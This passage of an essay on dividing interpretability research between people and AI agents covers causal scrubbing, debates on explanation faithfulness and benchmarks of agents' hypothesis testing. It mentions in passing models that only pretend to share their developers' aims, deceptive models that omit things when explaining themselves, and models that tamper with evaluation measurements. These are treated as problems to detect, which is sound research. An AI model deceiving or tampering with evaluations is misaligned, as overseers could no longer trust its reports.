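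They worry that agents analysing existing data cannot run new experiments, and so keep adding plausible explanations without ruling any out. POPPER has this limitation because it works with fixed databases. In interpretability, however, an agent with access to the model can run the intervention that would settle a dispute. This is largely why Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents.

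However, Fa and Culjak support only the half of this division in which AI does the testing. They would have the agent that wrote an analysis also try to refute it, and they expect agents to eventually control the whole scientific process.

### Models that nobody can describe

Large models may have no explanation that a person could state, a possibility Redwood Research raised when it introduced causal scrubbing. Much of what a powerful AI system computes might be irreducibly complex, and even where an understandable explanation exists, it might be impractical to find.

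Much of Redwood's interest was in explanations that programs could use without any human or AI understanding them. For example, suppose people trust a weak model but not a strong one, and the two take similar actions. A program could search for explanations of each model's actions, and the structure of those explanations might reveal that the strong model was only pretending to share its developers' aims.

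A searching agent could still test such explanations, because a formal hypothesis specifies which swaps are allowed whether or not anyone understands it. If Redwood's worry is right, then, it only rules out having people state the hypotheses. But people would no longer end up with an explanation they understand.

People can also make precise claims about a computation they don't understand. A doctor who doesn't know how a model diagnoses pneumonia can still claim that the diagnosis doesn't depend on the patient's surname. An agent can test this by changing surnames, or by replacing the activations that encode them. Such claims explain little about how the model works, but they may be what a user most needs to know.

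People might also learn to state hypotheses that they can't state now. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should teach people about itself in conversation, keeping track of what they already know. The model could also explain concepts that no human has yet thought of. They concede that this works poorly for deceptive models, which can leave things out. A separate agent could help by looking for cases that contradict what the model taught.

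### Shlegeris's retrospective

Buck Shlegeris now wishes the causal scrubbing team had never tried to produce faithful explanations. Shlegeris's review under the original article says the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. Shlegeris thinks that nobody has ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model and that the field won't be able to. Shlegeris therefore considers measuring faithfulness not very important, and thinks causal scrubbing found few users partly because it shows how unimpressive explanations are.

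Shlegeris would judge methods that use a model's internals by their performance on downstream tasks. One such task is detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to evaluate it. Another is training a strong model to perform well with only a weaker supervisor.

One reply mentioned successes with small models, but these don't answer the claim about large ones. Thomas Kwa asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism extended to unlabelled circuits, which are small sets of components that do a task well without an explanation of what each part does. Another commenter thought Shlegeris meant only explanations that humans can fully understand. An unlabelled circuit can still have counterexamples, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed by comparing circuits with full models.

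The main dispute in an earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023), was over how much an explanation has to cover. The sceptics argued that explanations of large models may have to account for about 99% of performance, because most of a language model's performance, measured against a very crude baseline, comes from simple things that even GPT-2 small can do. By their rough estimate, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. One that captured 90% might cover only abilities that were never a safety concern.

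Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found this point compelling but doubted the conclusion. Nanda argued that the differences that matter for safety come from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, rather than from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere, so an explanation of those places could be useful even if it left out much else. But Nanda agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features would probably require something like 99.9%.

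The explanations available at the time were far from either figure. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying. The general account of this head explained 77% of its effect, and a more specific one explained 30–40%.

If Nanda is right about where the important differences lie, an agent should focus its search there. It could collect inputs that a large model handles correctly and a smaller one doesn't, then check whether the hypothesis holds on them. This would expose an explanation that covers only the easy 90%.

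Nanda has since moved closer to the sceptics. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda no longer expected to reverse-engineer models fully and described mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. Simple probes had also beaten more elaborate techniques.

Judging methods by downstream tasks is sensible, but an adversary is still needed. The claim "this probe detects deception" can fail on particular inputs, and an agent can search for those just as it searches for failures of a circuit. If Shlegeris is right about large models, a competent agent should refute every detailed explanation of them that people propose, so using one would at least be an easy way to test his view.

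### Whether agents are worse at testing than at proposing

AI may be worse at testing hypotheses, the job this proposal gives it, than at proposing them. HyVE's agents usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they often planned tests that could not refute them. Khan and colleagues conclude that reliable validation is the key obstacle. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, notes that researchers have been slow to examine how agents design tests. Test design matters because an agent that changes its method, dataset and settings at once cannot tell which change affected the result.

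A common fault is testing only cases that should fit the hypothesis. Suppose a hidden rule allows all whole numbers, but a player thinks it allows only even ones. The player can discover the mistake by trying 3, but not by trying 4. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) measured how often language models' tests refuted their own wrong hypotheses in games of this kind. The rate was 59.2% for the best model, GPT-OSS-20B, and 18.0% for the worst, Llama 4 Maverick. Models with a stronger preference for confirming tests tended to refute fewer of their wrong hypotheses (a rank correlation of −0.94).

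The gap between proposing and testing seems smaller in stronger models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) asked ten models to work out which of 20 mechanisms was driving a chemical reaction. A model could run five experiments, choosing the starting concentrations each time. After each experiment, it was told how well every mechanism fitted the data so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 identified the mechanism more often than a fixed set of evenly spread experiments did. GPT-5.4, which had written HyVE's best test plans, only matched the fixed set.

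Other language models graded the written reasoning. The strongest agents scored well throughout, while weaker ones could often tell the hypotheses apart but couldn't design a good test. In one case, two agents had narrowed the problem to the same few mechanisms. One mechanism needed an extra molecule of the starting material, so the better agent proposed cutting the supply of that material to see whether the reaction stalled. The other agent proposed adding product, which had little to do with the difference between the mechanisms.

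The grades for experimental design are less certain than the accuracy figures, because one of the two human experts agreed with them only moderately. Kuroki and colleagues also told nine of the models to work through the reasoning steps explicitly. All nine then wrote higher-rated predictions, but none became clearly more accurate.

A program that simulated all the candidate mechanisms before choosing each experiment did better than the best agent. A searching agent with an explicit rival hypothesis could similarly calculate what the rival and the human's hypothesis each predict for thousands of possible interventions before choosing which to run.

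*Beyond Accuracy* is weak evidence about progress over time, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among HyVE's models. Results for newer models are mixed. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) detected no confirmation bias in Claude Opus 5 but an effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol. In Tan and colleagues' study of SAE features, success depended less on how much the agents explored than on whether they designed informative counterexamples and read the results correctly. Even Claude Opus 5 sometimes submitted a feature after its own test had produced evidence against that feature. So the weakness persists in some newer models, though comparing them directly with HyVE's models would require rating their test plans on the same circuits.

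Who should state hypotheses and who should test them depends on how agents compare with people at each job, so even a lasting gap between agents' abilities at the two jobs wouldn't settle the question. The choice also depends on the consequences of mistakes. A badly designed test wastes computing time and makes a failed search less informative, but it can't turn a false counterexample into a real one.

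When people state a hypothesis properly, they also do part of the test design. The HyVE agent that failed to test its own claim about earlier words would have been much less likely to make that mistake if a person had written out the prediction.

### Other ways to divide the work

If agents are better at proposing hypotheses, they could write them and people could test them. Redwood Research hoped that models could learn to produce understandable explanations with high causal scrubbing scores. But training for a high score also rewards false hypotheses that exploit the method's gaps. And if people had to design the tests, agents could produce hypotheses much faster than people could check them, which would worsen the bottleneck Tan describes.

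AI can also both state and test the hypotheses, as in *Mechanist*. This is fast, but in the case studies the agents that proposed, tested and verified all ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the verifier may miss the same things the proposer missed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent likewise proposes and tests its own labels. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a protocol that records every hypothesis, test and change of belief so that people can trace them. More capable models used the protocol more fully.

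In a third arrangement, one agent proposes hypotheses and an opposing agent tries to refute them. Xing's *TRIAGE* does this in drug discovery, where one agent nominates biological targets for drugs and two others try to refute the nominations by searching for contrary evidence and simulating interventions. *Against Homogeneous Consensus* argues that the proposer and the challenger should be different kinds of agent, because similar ones tend to agree. It supports this with an illustrative simulation about the causes of Alzheimer's disease, which is a reason to try the idea but not evidence that it works. Opposing agents could handle hypotheses too complicated for people to write, and the challenger would still have no reason to defend the proposer's hypothesis. But if people can't understand the result, they have to rely entirely on the challenger's detection rate.

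Barez (2026) gives people a different role in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, where experts in a field such as medicine ask why a model gave an answer, without needing to know anything about its internals. An agent turns the question into testable hypotheses, finds the components responsible and explains them in the expert's own terms. If the expert spots a mistake, the agent changes the model permanently and checks for side effects. Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, which is close to the practical test Shlegeris wants.

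This uses human knowledge where it is strongest. In one of Barez's examples, a model attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, and the doctor knows, as no interpretability researcher would, that the usual assumption doesn't hold for this patient. But the doctor can judge only whether the reasoning is medically sound, not whether the model reasoned that way. The doctor could accept a false account of the model's internals if it made medical sense, so an agent would still have to test the account by intervening on the model.

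The expert's correction can be wrong too. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the agenda treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis that the model overlooked. But breathlessness after a long flight is a recognised warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, and jet lag doesn't explain it. A permanent change that made the model favour jet lag could endanger later patients. Before anyone applied such a correction, a searching agent could treat it as a hypothesis and look for cases where it would harm patients.
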